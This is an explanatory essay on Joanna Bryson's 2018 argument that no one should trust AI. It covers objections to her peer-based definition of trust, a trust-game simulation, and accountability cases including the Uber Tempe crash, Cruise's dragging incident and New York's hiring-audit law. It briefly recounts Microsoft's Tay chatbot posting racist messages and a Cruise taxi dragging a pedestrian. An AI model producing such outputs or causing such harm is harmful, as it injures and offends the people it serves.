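# Joanna Bryson's "No One Should Trust AI" (2018): the argument, its uses and the objections

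## What does the essay argue, and where did it come from?

*No One Should Trust AI* (2018), an essay of about 800 words by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, argues that trust is the wrong attitude towards artificial intelligence (AI). Bryson holds that trust belongs between equals who take each other's word without knowing for certain what the other will do. An AI system is a product whose makers can test it, keep records of how they built it and pay for the harm it causes, and she thinks the law should require them to do so. The United Nations University Centre for Policy Research, a think tank within the UN system, published the essay on 13 November 2018, around the time that a European Commission expert group began to popularise the phrase "trustworthy AI".

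Bryson works on AI, ethics and natural intelligence, and has degrees in behavioural science, psychology, AI and computer science. Bryson's curriculum vitae lists a post at the University of Bath from 2002 to January 2020 and, since then, a professorship of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, a governance university in Berlin.

The essay belongs to a series that the Centre had opened a month earlier. Cockayne and Pauwels (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, launched the series by asking whether the multilateral system would survive AI. They worried that AI might shift power, either by concentrating control over information in a few hands or by spreading it widely. Either way, they expected it to change how far people trust their own country's institutions, how far states trust one another, and how much faith anyone puts in international rules. They took their mandate from the United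 Nations' *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies* (2018), an internal plan for how UN bodies should engage with such technologies. According to the United Nations University's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Governance* page, the series had three themes: AI's effect on the global order, the governance of AI, and scenarios for its future. It was meant to help member states and UN agencies work out their own roles. Bryson's piece fits the governance theme. Bryson (2018), in the personal publication list *Posts in 2018*, calls it "invited, reviewed, and edited", which is more scrutiny than most blog posts get, though it carries the usual disclaimer that the opinions are the author's own.

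### The essay from start to finish

Bryson begins by defining trust as "a relationship between peers" in which one party does not know for certain what the other will do but believes the other's promises. A parent trusts a friend in this sense when relying on the friend's promise to collect a child from school. The two are equals, and the parent cannot be sure that the friend will turn up.

People plan their mornings around an alarm clock, but they don't feel betrayed when it fails. Philosophers call this attitude reliance rather than trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, which uses the alarm clock as a stock example, follows Richard Holton in defining reliance as planning on the supposition that something will happen, even if one doubts it. Annette Baier argued that people can feel betrayed by a failure if they trusted, but only disappointed if they merely relied.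 Beyond a certain point, monitoring and constraining someone more closely also means trusting them less. Bryson's essay never uses the word "reliance", but the distinction suits her argument well because the remedy she proposes consists largely of monitoring.

Bryson then defines AI as "a set of system development techniques" with which machines compute actions or knowledge from data. Her first conclusion is that nobody can trust AI. She argues that trust holds between peers, that only other techniques of the same kind could be AI's peers, and that techniques do not trust anything.

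This argument is quick, and it works best when "AI" means a method. But people who say they trust a navigation app mean a particular product, and Bryson also writes of "an AI system" from the second paragraph on. She does not separately prove that a system cannot be a peer, although a later passage on punishment provides some material for such a proof.

Bryson argues in the second paragraph that, "more importantly", no human should *need* to trust an AI system, because building AI for accountability is both possible and desirable. Instead of trusting the system, people can know in advance how likely it is to do its assigned task and nothing else. When it causes damage, they need to know that they can hold the human beings behind it to account.

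Accountability has a fairly exact meaning in political science. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A tennis club's treasurer is accountable in this way, because the treasurer has to present the books each year to the members, who can query an entry, reject the accounts or elect somebody else. Posting the books on the club's website would not be enough. Bovens treats transparency as at most a precondition of accountability, because it doesn't require any particular body to look at the figures. He traces the word to the bookkeeping of William I of England, who in 1085 required the property holders of his realm to render a count of what they possessed.

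Bryson argues that accountability is possible for AI, though many people think it isn't because the systems are complex, learn from data or have some kind of autonomy. Bryson's reason is that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, and the people who staff those institutions also learn and have autonomy, with brains "far more inscrutable" than any system that humans have deliberately built. Accounts and logs of who does what, and why, are enough to assign credit and blame, so an auditor does not need to scan a banker's brain. If the comparison holds, examining the inside of a learning system matters less than keeping a good record of what the people and the machine did.

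Bryson offers driverless cars as evidence that such records are possible for AI. After every death involving one, she writes, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived, how it had interpreted the sensor readings and why it had acted as it did, and the companies were held accountable. States regulate the car industry well because cars are dangerous, but most software has escaped such regulation. Bryson cites foreign interference in close elections through social media as a sign of the damage software can do. She therefore argues that software, with or without AI, should be treated like other manufactured products, with either the manufacturer or the owner or operator liable for the damage it causes. Otherwise, she warns, malicious actors will try to escape liability by pointing to the system's autonomy or even its consciousness.

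What would developers have to do? Bryson's list is concrete:

- log what code they write, along with when, why and by whom;
- log which software and data libraries they use, and on what hardware they develop the system;
- carry out and document appropriate tests before release;
- monitor and maintain the program while it is in use.

Together these amount to due diligence. The developer must prove it and is liable if the proof fails, so an injured person would not have to show where the developer had been careless. In Bovens's terms, the developer can use the logs to explain its conduct, and a court can serve as the forum.

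Bryson argues that enforcement should fall mostly to local prosecutors, working alongside specialist regulators at local, national and transnational level. Many companies that create AI operate across borders, so states also have to coordinate. She cites the European Union as a precedent, because its members have shown how nations can agree treaties on standards and then implement them at home. In a single sentence, she suggests that nations may increasingly negotiate such treaties with transnational corporations too, which may have been the boldest idea in the essay for its UN readers.

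Bryson also opposes legal personhood for AI, the status that lets a company hold rights and duties and be sued in its own name. She holds that nobody should ever present an AI system as responsible or as a legal entity in itself. The law deters people, she argues, because they suffer when they lose status, liberty or property, and nobody today can build an AI system that such losses would affect as they affect a human or even another social animal. An AI with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company", a hollow entity that takes on the obligations its owners want to avoid.

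The essay ends with Bryson's hope that, at a time of inequality and political polarisation, people will treat AI as a tool for knowledge and communication, and use it for "increasing the trustworthiness of our institutions and ourselves". She therefore still sees a place for trust in public life. A month earlier, Cockayne and Pauwels had worried about much the same kind of trust.

### Two claims

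The essay makes two main claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that nobody *can* trust AI, because trust is a relationship between peers. Better engineering has little bearing on this claim, since making a machine safer would not make it more of a peer. The second is that nobody *needs to* trust AI. This claim is about engineering and law, and it depends on whether developers keep logs, whether the logs are enough to explain what happened, and whether prosecutors act on them.

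A reader may reject the essay's definition of trust, which limits it to peers, and still accept its policy. Some philosophers hold that to trust people is simply to see the risk of relying on them as low, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Karen Jones, calls a "risk-assessment" view. Anyone who extends that view to machines can say that they trust a well-tested one and still want its maker to keep records and pay for damage. Someone who accepts the definition but doubts that logs and liability will work is in a less comfortable position, because they have to conclude that people depend on machines which they cannot trust and for which nobody effectively answers.

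Bryson relies more on the second claim. Bryson's publication list summarizes the essay without mentioning peers: people ought to build AI for accountability, and "then we would have certain knowledge of who's at fault, and trust isn't needed". (For the science, the list points to a paper on trust that Bryson wrote with Paul Rauwolf.) Certain knowledge of fault is a lot to promise, and it goes beyond the essay's demand that people be able to hold somebody to account. The "ought" also limits the claim to AI that developers have built properly, and Bryson concedes in the essay that not all AI meets the standard of driverless cars.

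The title also fits the second claim better. If trusting AI were impossible, there would be little point in telling people not to do it.

### AI as an artefact

Both claims rest on a view that Bryson has held since the 1990s, that AI is an artefact which people design and build, and for which some of them are therefore responsible. The view still appears in the abstract for Max Planck Law's talk on 25 September 2026, *How and Why Maintain Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty*, according to which both generative and conventional AI "express capital and existing human culture, not personality".

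In *No one should trust AI*, a December 2018 blog post announcing the essay of the same title, Bryson (2018) dates the start of this research to 1993, though an earlier account gives the mid-1990s. Doctoral students from MIT and Harvard kept walking past a vaguely human-shaped robot and remarking that it would be unethical to unplug it, even though it did not work at all. Working robots shaped like insects attracted no moral attention, so the concern seemed to come from the robot's shape rather than its ability. Bryson's first ethics publication, "Just Another Artifact", followed in 1998, according to SCAI's *Joanna J. Bryson* (2023), a conference biography, and in 2010 Bryson was a key author of the "Principles of Robotics" for the UK research councils.

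The view's most notorious statement appeared the same year. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, a chapter in a book on artificial companions, Bryson (2010) argued that people should build, market and legally treat robots "as slaves, not companion peers". Bryson used "slave" to mean an owned servant, and explicitly not an owned person. The chapter rests on four claims: servants are useful, provided no one is dehumanised; a robot can be a servant without being a person; people may rightly own robots; and it would be wrong to let people think that their robots are persons. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, Bryson expressed regret for the title, because readers could not separate the word from the history of human slavery and took the chapter to recommend treating human-like beings badly.

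The essay argues that people are responsible for the robots they make and own. Robots exist only because people decide to make them, and people determine their goals, either directly or by specifying how the robots learn. Harm done with a robot is therefore ordinarily the operator's fault, as with any tool, though it may be the manufacturer's if poor manufacturing caused a malfunction. Bryson compares letting a robot take the legal blame to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, when ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command. Responsibility can also be lost without advanced AI. When the six o'clock train on a Sunday morning fails to stop at an unstaffed station, nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi to the airport. Bryson adds that builders have a duty to make robots that their owners owe nothing to. If robots had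 mass-produced bodies and continuous off-site backups, no one would need to hesitate over whether to save a human or a robot from a burning building.

The 2018 essay repeats much of this, including the word "peer", the split of liability between operator and manufacturer, and the fear that institutions will use their machines to avoid responsibility. It also returns to the subject of vanity. In 2010 Bryson thought the narcissism of wanting a robot for a peer was "probably mostly harmless"; the 2018 essay tells readers not to fixate on "narcissistic pursuits". But the emphasis has moved from what people owe to robots to what the people behind AI owe to everyone else.

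"Patiency Is Not a Virtue", a journal article that Bryson also published in 2018, gives the view a more careful foundation. It defines a moral agent as something that a society holds responsible for its actions, and a moral patient as something whose well-being a society takes itself to be responsible for. Bryson's summary of the article argues that AI and ethics are both artefacts, so AI has no "necessary position" in society. People therefore have to decide what to build and how to treat it, whereas debates over whether machines deserve either status often assume that there is a fact to discover. Bryson argues against building AI that would compete for rights that societies already struggle to offer eight billion people.

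The essay takes from the article the claim that AI's status is for people to decide, which is why the passage on legal personhood reads as a recommendation. But the article also gives reason to doubt the flat statement that "no one actually can trust AI". In the article, Bryson accepts that a society could make AI a moral agent or patient, but argues that doing so would be a mistake. If people choose the standing of the things they build, then it is at least partly their choice that AI is not a peer, and Bryson wants them to keep making that choice.

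## Does trust require equals?

Set out in steps, Bryson's argument that nobody *can* trust AI is:

1. Trust is a relationship between peers.
2. AI is a set of system development techniques.
3. Only other software development techniques can be peers with AI.
4. Those techniques do not trust anything.
5. So nobody can trust AI.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If somebody trusted AI, that person would have to be AI's peer, and therefore a software development technique, which cannot trust anything. Rejecting the conclusion means rejecting a premise, and the obvious candidate is the definition of trust, for which the essay gives neither an argument nor a source. Under that definition, trust requires peers, uncertainty and belief in a promise. Only the peer requirement excludes machines, since people are often uncertain what an AI system will do, and its maker usually promises a good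 deal on its behalf.

Even if every premise is true, the argument applies only to AI as a set of techniques. By the same reasoning, nobody can trust surgery, which is also a set of techniques, but that doesn't settle whether a patient can trust a surgeon. To apply the argument to a chatbot, Bryson also needs the premise that no product can be a person's peer.

The computer scientists Lewis, Marsh and Pitt quote the argument in *AI vs “AI”* and object to its definition of AI. They say the definition conflates today's technology with "AI" as a marketing label and leaves out synthetic minds, their term for mind-like machines that someone may build one day. They see no obvious reason why being made by people would prevent such a mind from ever bearing responsibility.

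### The trust game behind the essay

Bryson cites Rauwolf and Bryson (2018), *Expectations of Fairness and Trust Co-Evolve in Environments of Partial Information*, as the science behind the essay, so a reader might look there for a defence of the peer premise. Rauwolf and Bryson simulated the trust game, a standard exercise in experimental economics. An investor starts with one unit and either keeps it or stakes it with a trustee. The stake grows by a factor *b*, which they set at 3, and the trustee returns a share *r* of the result. The investor gets back 3*r* and profits only if *r* is above 1/3. A trustee with *r* = 0.5 returns 1.5 units, while one with *r* = 0.2 returns 0.6 and leaves the investor worse off. In a single round with a stranger, the trustee gains nothing by returning anything, so in game theory the investor's best choice is to keep the unit, though in experiments people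 tend to invest anyway.

The simulation had 500 investors and 500 trustees. Each trustee had a fixed *r*, and each investor had a level of trust, meaning the probability of staking the unit with an unknown trustee. In every round, an investor met *k* randomly chosen trustees and had a chance *q* of knowing each one's *r*. The investor took the best known return if it was above 1/3. Otherwise, the investor either staked the unit with an unknown trustee or kept it, depending on the level of trust. After 500 rounds, the strategies that had earned more spread through each population, with small random changes, and the next generation played.

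The chance that an investor knows nothing about any of the trustees on offer in a given round is (1 − *q*)^*k*. With four trustees and *q* = 0.5, this is 6.25%, or about 31 of an investor's 500 rounds. At *q* = 0.9 it is 0.01%, and about 19 investors in 20 would know something about at least one trustee in every round.

Trust evolved when investors had partial information about trustees. Trustees who return too little lose the investors who know about it, so returns rise and trusting a stranger becomes reasonable. Rauwolf and Bryson confirmed an earlier result that trust is profitable as long as the chance of knowing at least one trustee's *r* exceeds 1/*b*, here 1/3. If *q* is the chance of knowing any given trustee's *r*, it has to be about 0.1 with four trustees on offer and about 1/3 with only one.

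When investors had plenty of both information and choice, they no longer needed trust. They almost always knew of a good offer, so those who would have trusted a stranger earned the same as those who wouldn't, and the average level of trust drifted. Choice mattered as well as information, since a single trustee returned barely more than 1/3 however much the investor knew, while several trustees competing under full information returned nearly everything. On her publication list, Bryson concludes that "the more you know, the less you need to trust", but that people with no information or no choice of partner give others no reason to be trustworthy.

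A second experiment complicates the idea that trust only makes up for missing information. Rauwolf and Bryson let investors evolve a minimum share they would accept from a known trustee. With partial information and a choice of partners, investors came to refuse offers that would have made them a profit, and they earned more overall as a result. When Rauwolf and Bryson then fixed trust at zero, refusing such offers brought no benefit. An investor who is willing to try a stranger can reject a low offer and look elsewhere, which pushes all the trustees to return more. The result held for several values of *b*, for up to 15 partners and for populations ten times as large.

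The study supports the view that knowledge can replace trust, which helps Bryson's second claim, that nobody *needs* to trust AI. But investors in the game know what a trustee will return before they invest. Test results might give users of an AI system similar knowledge. Logs and lawsuits mostly help people establish fault after something has gone wrong, and the simulation has no counterpart to that.

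Rauwolf and Bryson's game does not support the premise that trust requires peers. Investors and trustees belong to separate populations and never swap roles, and nobody makes a promise. "Trust" in the game means only a willingness to stake something without information, and a person could show that towards a bank or a horse. Rauwolf and Bryson mention separate work in which they drew both roles from one population, which is closer to a game among equals. They expected this to extend cooperation, but cautioned that more cooperation does not necessarily mean more trust.

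The game also doesn't involve machines. Wilson, Rauwolf and Bryson later made the connection to AI themselves in *Evolutionary Psychology and Artificial Intelligence*, writing that "Improving transparency in AI reduces the need to trust AI." They also described some drawbacks of replacing trust between people with information. Trust lets someone in a desperate situation get help before others have approved a plan, and it means a society doesn't have to prepare for every contingency. A community that relies on full information may lose some of that flexibility and become more uniform.

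### Dogs, hospitals and surgeons

If there is no evidence for the peer premise, everyday counterexamples matter more. Lewis and colleagues give the example of service dogs. A dog is not its owner's peer, yet the owner trusts it not to walk them into the path of a car. The dog trusts its owner too, and neither has promised anything. Lewis and colleagues add that Bryson's definition implies human exceptionalism, because it excludes trust involving any non-human party.

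In the textbook chapter *The Elephant in the Room*, Marsh (2021) writes as the owner of such a dog, Jessie, and adds horses, governments, companies, teachers and surgeons to the list. Marsh also thinks that those we trust need not know that we trust them. Pedestrians trust drivers who have never heard of them, and a government knows that its citizens exist but seldom knows them individually.

The surgeon is the easiest case for Bryson. A surgeon knows far more than the patient, but both are adults whom society holds responsible, and the patient can sue. If "peer" means someone of the same moral and legal standing, they are peers. Governments and companies fit that definition less easily, and dogs fit it least easily.

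The philosopher Pepijn Al (2023) has a better reply to these cases in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, though it means dropping the demand for peers. He starts from what trust is for. People are vulnerable because they depend on others, but other people, unlike the weather, can respond to being counted on. A trustworthy friend keeps a secret partly because you trusted them with it. So the trusted party must be able to respond to trust, but need not be an equal.

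In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary for general readers, Pepijn Al applies this test to several difficult cases. A hospital passes if the people in it care that patients are counting on them, but not if they are indifferent, even if it delivers perfect care. A dog passes if it responds to the trust placed in it, while a parrot that talks on command fails. A recommendation algorithm also fails, since YouTube will not suggest better videos because a viewer trusts it. The summary concludes that people should rely on AI and place their trust in its developers and in the people and institutions that use it.

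This argument reaches nearly the same conclusion as Bryson's from a premise that is much easier to defend. Marsh's examples still pose some difficulty for it, because a driver can hardly respond to the trust of an unnoticed pedestrian. Pepijn Al could answer that drivers know in general that pedestrians are counting on them. A chatbot may be a more serious problem. Pepijn Al limits the journal article's claim to "narrow" AI systems, and a chatbot's output does depend on what the user types, including "I'm counting on you". One could say that the chatbot responds only to the words and not to the trust, but one would then have to explain the difference, and the same question could come up about the dog.

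Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion by considering motives, again without relying on equality. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) discusses Annette Baier's view that trusting people means relying on their good will, and Russell Hardin's view that it involves believing that one's own interests are bound up in theirs. Unlike a human clinician, who can have good will towards a patient, an AI system has none.

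### Bryson's later case for peers

Bryson came closer to defending the peer premise in 2021, in a two-minute statement written for an event but never delivered. It describes trust as a relationship between peers "where we turn a blind eye to each other's actions", which leaves room for innovation, privacy and human error. Bryson thinks societies need this kind of trust, but not towards artefacts, governments or corporations. Bryson argues that people should demand transparency from those, and accountability from individual humans who have the power to change things.

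The definition of trust changed between 2018 and 2021. In the 2018 version, the person who trusts doesn't know for certain what the other will do, and in the simulation an investor with full information has no use for trust. In the 2021 version, people could check what their neighbours are doing but choose not to. Trust of this kind may become more valuable as digital records make it easier to watch everybody. The new definition also suggests why trust might need equals, though Bryson doesn't give the reason explicitly. Choosing not to check on someone is fairly safe if they have about as much power as you do and would mind losing your good opinion, but it is much less safe with a government.

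Bryson also discusses peers and trust in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Cooperation*, an undated set of slides on the US National Academies website that cites work from 2021. She says that moral agents are "approximately peers" because they enforce responsibilities on one another, and that trust is "cooperation without micromanagement". She argues that AI cannot be a peer because even a person who is owned cannot meaningfully consent, let alone a thing that somebody designed. She adds that nobody can design into AI, or maintain in it, an equivalent of what social sanctions feel like to humans and other social animals.

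The point about sanctions is more useful because it finally gives a reason why a product cannot be a peer. If a machine loses nothing by letting people down, they have little power over it. But Bryson has made the claim stronger without adding much argument. In the 2018 essay she wrote that nobody could build such an AI "today", whereas on the slide she says that it cannot be done. Lewis and colleagues would want to know what rules it out. The argument also supports a different conclusion from the essay's, that people would be unwise to stop checking on a machine. Many people do stop, so the argument can't show that trusting AI is impossible.

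In the same slides, Bryson says that citizens "shouldn't trust corporations or governments". This is consistent with her view that trust requires equals, since a citizen is not a corporation's equal. It also answers the objection that people trust institutions, but only by telling them to give up an attitude that many of them think reasonable. It fits poorly with the 2018 essay's closing hope for more trustworthy institutions, since it is unclear why institutions should be trustworthy if nobody ought to trust them. Perhaps Bryson means that they should pass inspection.

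Bryson and Pepijn Al also disagree here. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic program that misses a patient's tumour. Pepijn Al would say the patient was right to trust the hospital, if its staff cared about that trust, and may now feel betrayed. On Bryson's view, the patient should have been able to demand the records from the start. They agree that blaming the program makes no sense.

### People trust machines anyway

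Some researchers think the debate over whether people can trust AI misses the point, because people already do. Lewis and Marsh (2022), in *What is it like to trust a rock?*, propose helping people to trust well. They treat trust as a rule of thumb that people use in all sorts of situations, and build a general model of how someone might decide whether to trust an AI system or another artefact for a specific purpose. Powers, Urquhart and colleagues (2025), in *What’s It Like to Trust an LLM*, list the features that a person judges in this model: competence, predictability, honesty and integrity, and willingness and benevolence. The person's general attitude to risk and the situation also affect the decision. Nothing in the list requires the two parties to be equals.

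Experiments from the 1990s lend this view some support. As Marsh recounts, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves had people work on a problem with a computer and then rate how well it had done. People who rated it on the same computer were more positive than those who moved to a different one, as if they did not want to hurt the first machine's feelings, even though they all knew it was a computer. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

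Bryson's best reply is that none of this shows that such trust is appropriate. Everett and colleagues themselves treat whether people trust AI and whether they should as separate questions. Even if philosophers are right that AI cannot take part in a relationship of trust, they say, people may still treat it as though it could. But the evidence does count against the claim that no one *can* trust AI, at least as psychologists use the word, though not against Bryson's claim that no one *should*. Psychologists often define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and people can have that attitude towards a machine.

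One can accept that people trust machines and still think they trust them too much. The habit may even be a reason to heed Bryson's title. Wilson and colleagues worry that people who see a robot as human-like will misjudge it even when its maker is open about how it works. These people may assume that the robot forgets most of what they say, as a person or a pet would, when it could be sending a full record to a company's servers. Information does not always correct such impressions. In a study of Airbnb that Wilson and colleagues cite, a listing's perceived trustworthiness depended more on the host's photo than on the host's reputation score. Powers and colleagues, who start from Lewis and Marsh's model, have similar worries about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Phrases such as "let me think about it" encourage users to expect something human, and people may transfer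 their trust in older, non-profit sources of knowledge to the companies that run the models.

Part of this disagreement is about what "trust" means. Lewis and colleagues prefer the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition, in which trust is a level of subjective probability that an agent will perform some action, assessed before one can monitor the action. Bryson wants people to replace trust with knowledge of how likely a system is to do its task. By Gambetta's definition, someone who has tested a system and puts that likelihood at 99% trusts it a great deal. Bryson would say that this person no longer needs to trust it. Many engineers would side with Gambetta. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) describes the most common notion of trust in technical fields as trusting a system that a technical evaluation has certified as reliable.

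The critics and Bryson are much closer on responsibility. Lewis and colleagues say that Bryson is "right on the mark" about people who hide behind their machines. Their example is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades to British school leavers in 2020. The public protested that the algorithm had got the grades wrong, but Lewis and colleagues think it almost certainly did what people had told it to do, and those people kept their jobs. In line with Bryson's argument, they even suspect that talk of trusting "AI" is itself the problem, because it removes accountability.

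### If nobody can see inside

Marsh accepts that people need less trust the more they know, but draws the opposite conclusion. The more people know about something, the better they can predict or control it, so transparency "just removes the need to trust in the first place". But Marsh holds that a neural network is opaque even to its creator once it has learned things the creator did not control. If information about AI will always be incomplete, trust is all people have left.

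(Psychologists may seem to contradict the first half of this. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a review which found that people tend to trust some kinds of AI *more* when its inner logic is apparent, though Everett and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Again the word has two senses. Seeing how something works can raise people's confidence in it while leaving them less to take on faith.)

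Rauwolf and Bryson's simulation partly answers Marsh. Trust does evolve under partial information, which is a point in Marsh's favour. But it fails when information gets too scarce, because trustees can then keep everything without losing business, so an investor does better to keep the unit. If AI really were opaque, and nobody could find out how well any of it performed, the game's result would be a reason not to use it.

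Not everybody has that option. Lewis and colleagues describe a call-centre company that proposed to watch its home workers through webcams, with an "artificial intelligence system" checking for breaches of the rules. The workers can't choose another system and may know little about this one. They don't have to trust it, in any of these senses, but they are still subject to it, so they need somebody who has to answer for it.

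Marsh doubts that there is always someone to hold responsible. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, was soon posting racist messages. Marsh argues that experience had turned Tay into something other than what Microsoft released, so that "There really is no-one to blame." This is close to the excuse that Bryson warns against in her essay. In an article with Lewis and Pitt, Marsh also dismisses the claim that a system is beyond its creators' control as an evasion of responsibility. Bryson would look at what the people did rather than at how the machine works. For Tay, she would ask who decided to let it learn from strangers on Twitter, and what they had tested first.

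## Can records, audits and liability replace trust?

Anyone who wants to know what Microsoft tested before it released Tay needs records of the testing. Bryson's second claim, that nobody *needs* to trust AI, depends on companies keeping such records and on outsiders being able to use them.

Suppose a hospital's software recommends ten times the right dose of a drug for a child. The code log would show which engineer changed the unit conversion, and why. The record of data and libraries might show that the training data mixed up milligrams and micrograms. Test documents would show whether anyone had tried the program on children's weights before release, and monitoring records would show whether nurses had already complained. An investigator could learn all this without understanding how the program weighs its inputs. Bryson (2020) points out in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics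 of Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning leaves room for such records, because people still choose the algorithm and the training data and decide when the system is good enough to release.

In an ordinary negligence case, the child's parents would have to prove that the software's maker was careless, and most of the evidence would be on the maker's computers. Bryson would reverse the burden of proof, so the parents would have to show only that the program caused the harm. A missing log, which would usually hurt the parents under the ordinary rule, would then hurt the maker, so companies would have a reason to keep good records even without inspections.

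But a maker who proves due diligence pays nothing, even if its program has injured somebody. This is hard to reconcile with Bryson's demand that the manufacturer, or the owner or operator, be accountable for "any damage it causes". Perhaps the hospital should pay then, but it may have been careful too.

### Tempe and San Francisco

As evidence that such records work, Bryson says the world could explain every fatal driverless-car crash within a week. On 18 March 2018, eight months before the essay appeared, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

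No such explanation was public within a week. Tempe police released camera footage after three days, but the first official account of what the software had done came on 24 May, 67 days after the crash, as Fortune (2018) reported. It was the *Preliminary Report* of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. According to the NTSB, the system detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact and classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it calculated that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Three Takeaways from NTSB’s Preliminary Report* (2018) noted that many questions remained unanswered.

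The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gave a full explanation only in November 2019. Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, although she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response. The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The car then sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because the engineers had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften a crash it could no longer avoid. The preliminary report had mentioned neither the pause nor the discarded positions.

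Bryson was largely right about the record. The car had logged what investigators needed, and Uber gave them data on the whole 39-minute trip. She was wrong about the week, because working out what the data meant took much longer. The investigators also relied on Uber to hand over the data.

Bryson also wrote that the companies are held to account, which is only partly true of Uber. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the human operator's distraction by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan, and less than five months before the crash it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). But the NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Fortune (2019) also reported that a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal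 liability" for Uber, and that the company settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years' probation. In 2010 Bryson had compared blaming a robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib. Nobody blamed the robot in Tempe, but the only person convicted of a crime was the operator, who was at the bottom of the chain of command.

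The crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a good test of what fast records can achieve, although it falls outside Bryson's claim because it was not fatal. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) largely owned. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what happened next in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. A 45-second video of the dragging, from nine of the car's cameras, was ready less than five hours after the crash. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials that day. In meetings with state and federal regulators, Cruise's staff played the video, or tried to, over a poor internet connection. They planned to rely on the video and did not mention the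 dragging. The connection worked in a later meeting with the city's transport, police and fire officials. One official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and staff replayed the video as many as half a dozen times. Bovens's forum has to be able to ask questions, and these officials could ask about the car's movement because they had seen it on the video.

Cruise's written reports were worse. The company left the dragging out of the reports due one day and ten days after the crash, according to the *Consent Order*, its 2024 settlement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator. It first included the dragging in a report on 3 November. By then California's motor vehicle department had learned of it from another agency and suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. Cruise first described the dragging publicly on the day of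 the suspension, 22 days after the crash.

Cruise paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a further criminal fine of $500,000 and an agreement to defer prosecution for three years (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Michigan Public (2024) reported that Cruise's chief executive and other senior executives had already resigned. Both penalties punished Cruise for what it left out of its reports, not for the dragging. That makes some sense under Bryson's scheme, which cannot work if companies can hide their logs with little penalty.

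### Audits in New York

The investigations of both crashes began after somebody had been hurt, whereas New York City's Local Law 144 relies on routine audits. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless they make sure it has had a bias audit and give candidates the required notices. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

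An auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. The audits cover only race and gender, and the law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. But the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers have considerable discretion in deciding whether their software falls under it. A missing audit report may mean a violation, or it may mean that the employer uses no such tool.

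City officials had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports that the city found one problem at 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. In a summary reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller explained that the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Job applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they are unlikely to complain. The law remains in force, and the city department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's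 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

This is a poor result for audits, but not quite for Bryson's proposal, because the city never adopted the proposal's most important step, which is to count missing documents against the employer. Under Local Law 144, an employer that publishes nothing is fairly safe.

A more general objection is that audits only move trust from the machine to the auditor. Quinn Emanuel's work for Cruise illustrates the problem. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. They blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead. About ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede,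 obstruct or influence its investigation. GM was also Quinn Emanuel's client, and Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noticed that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

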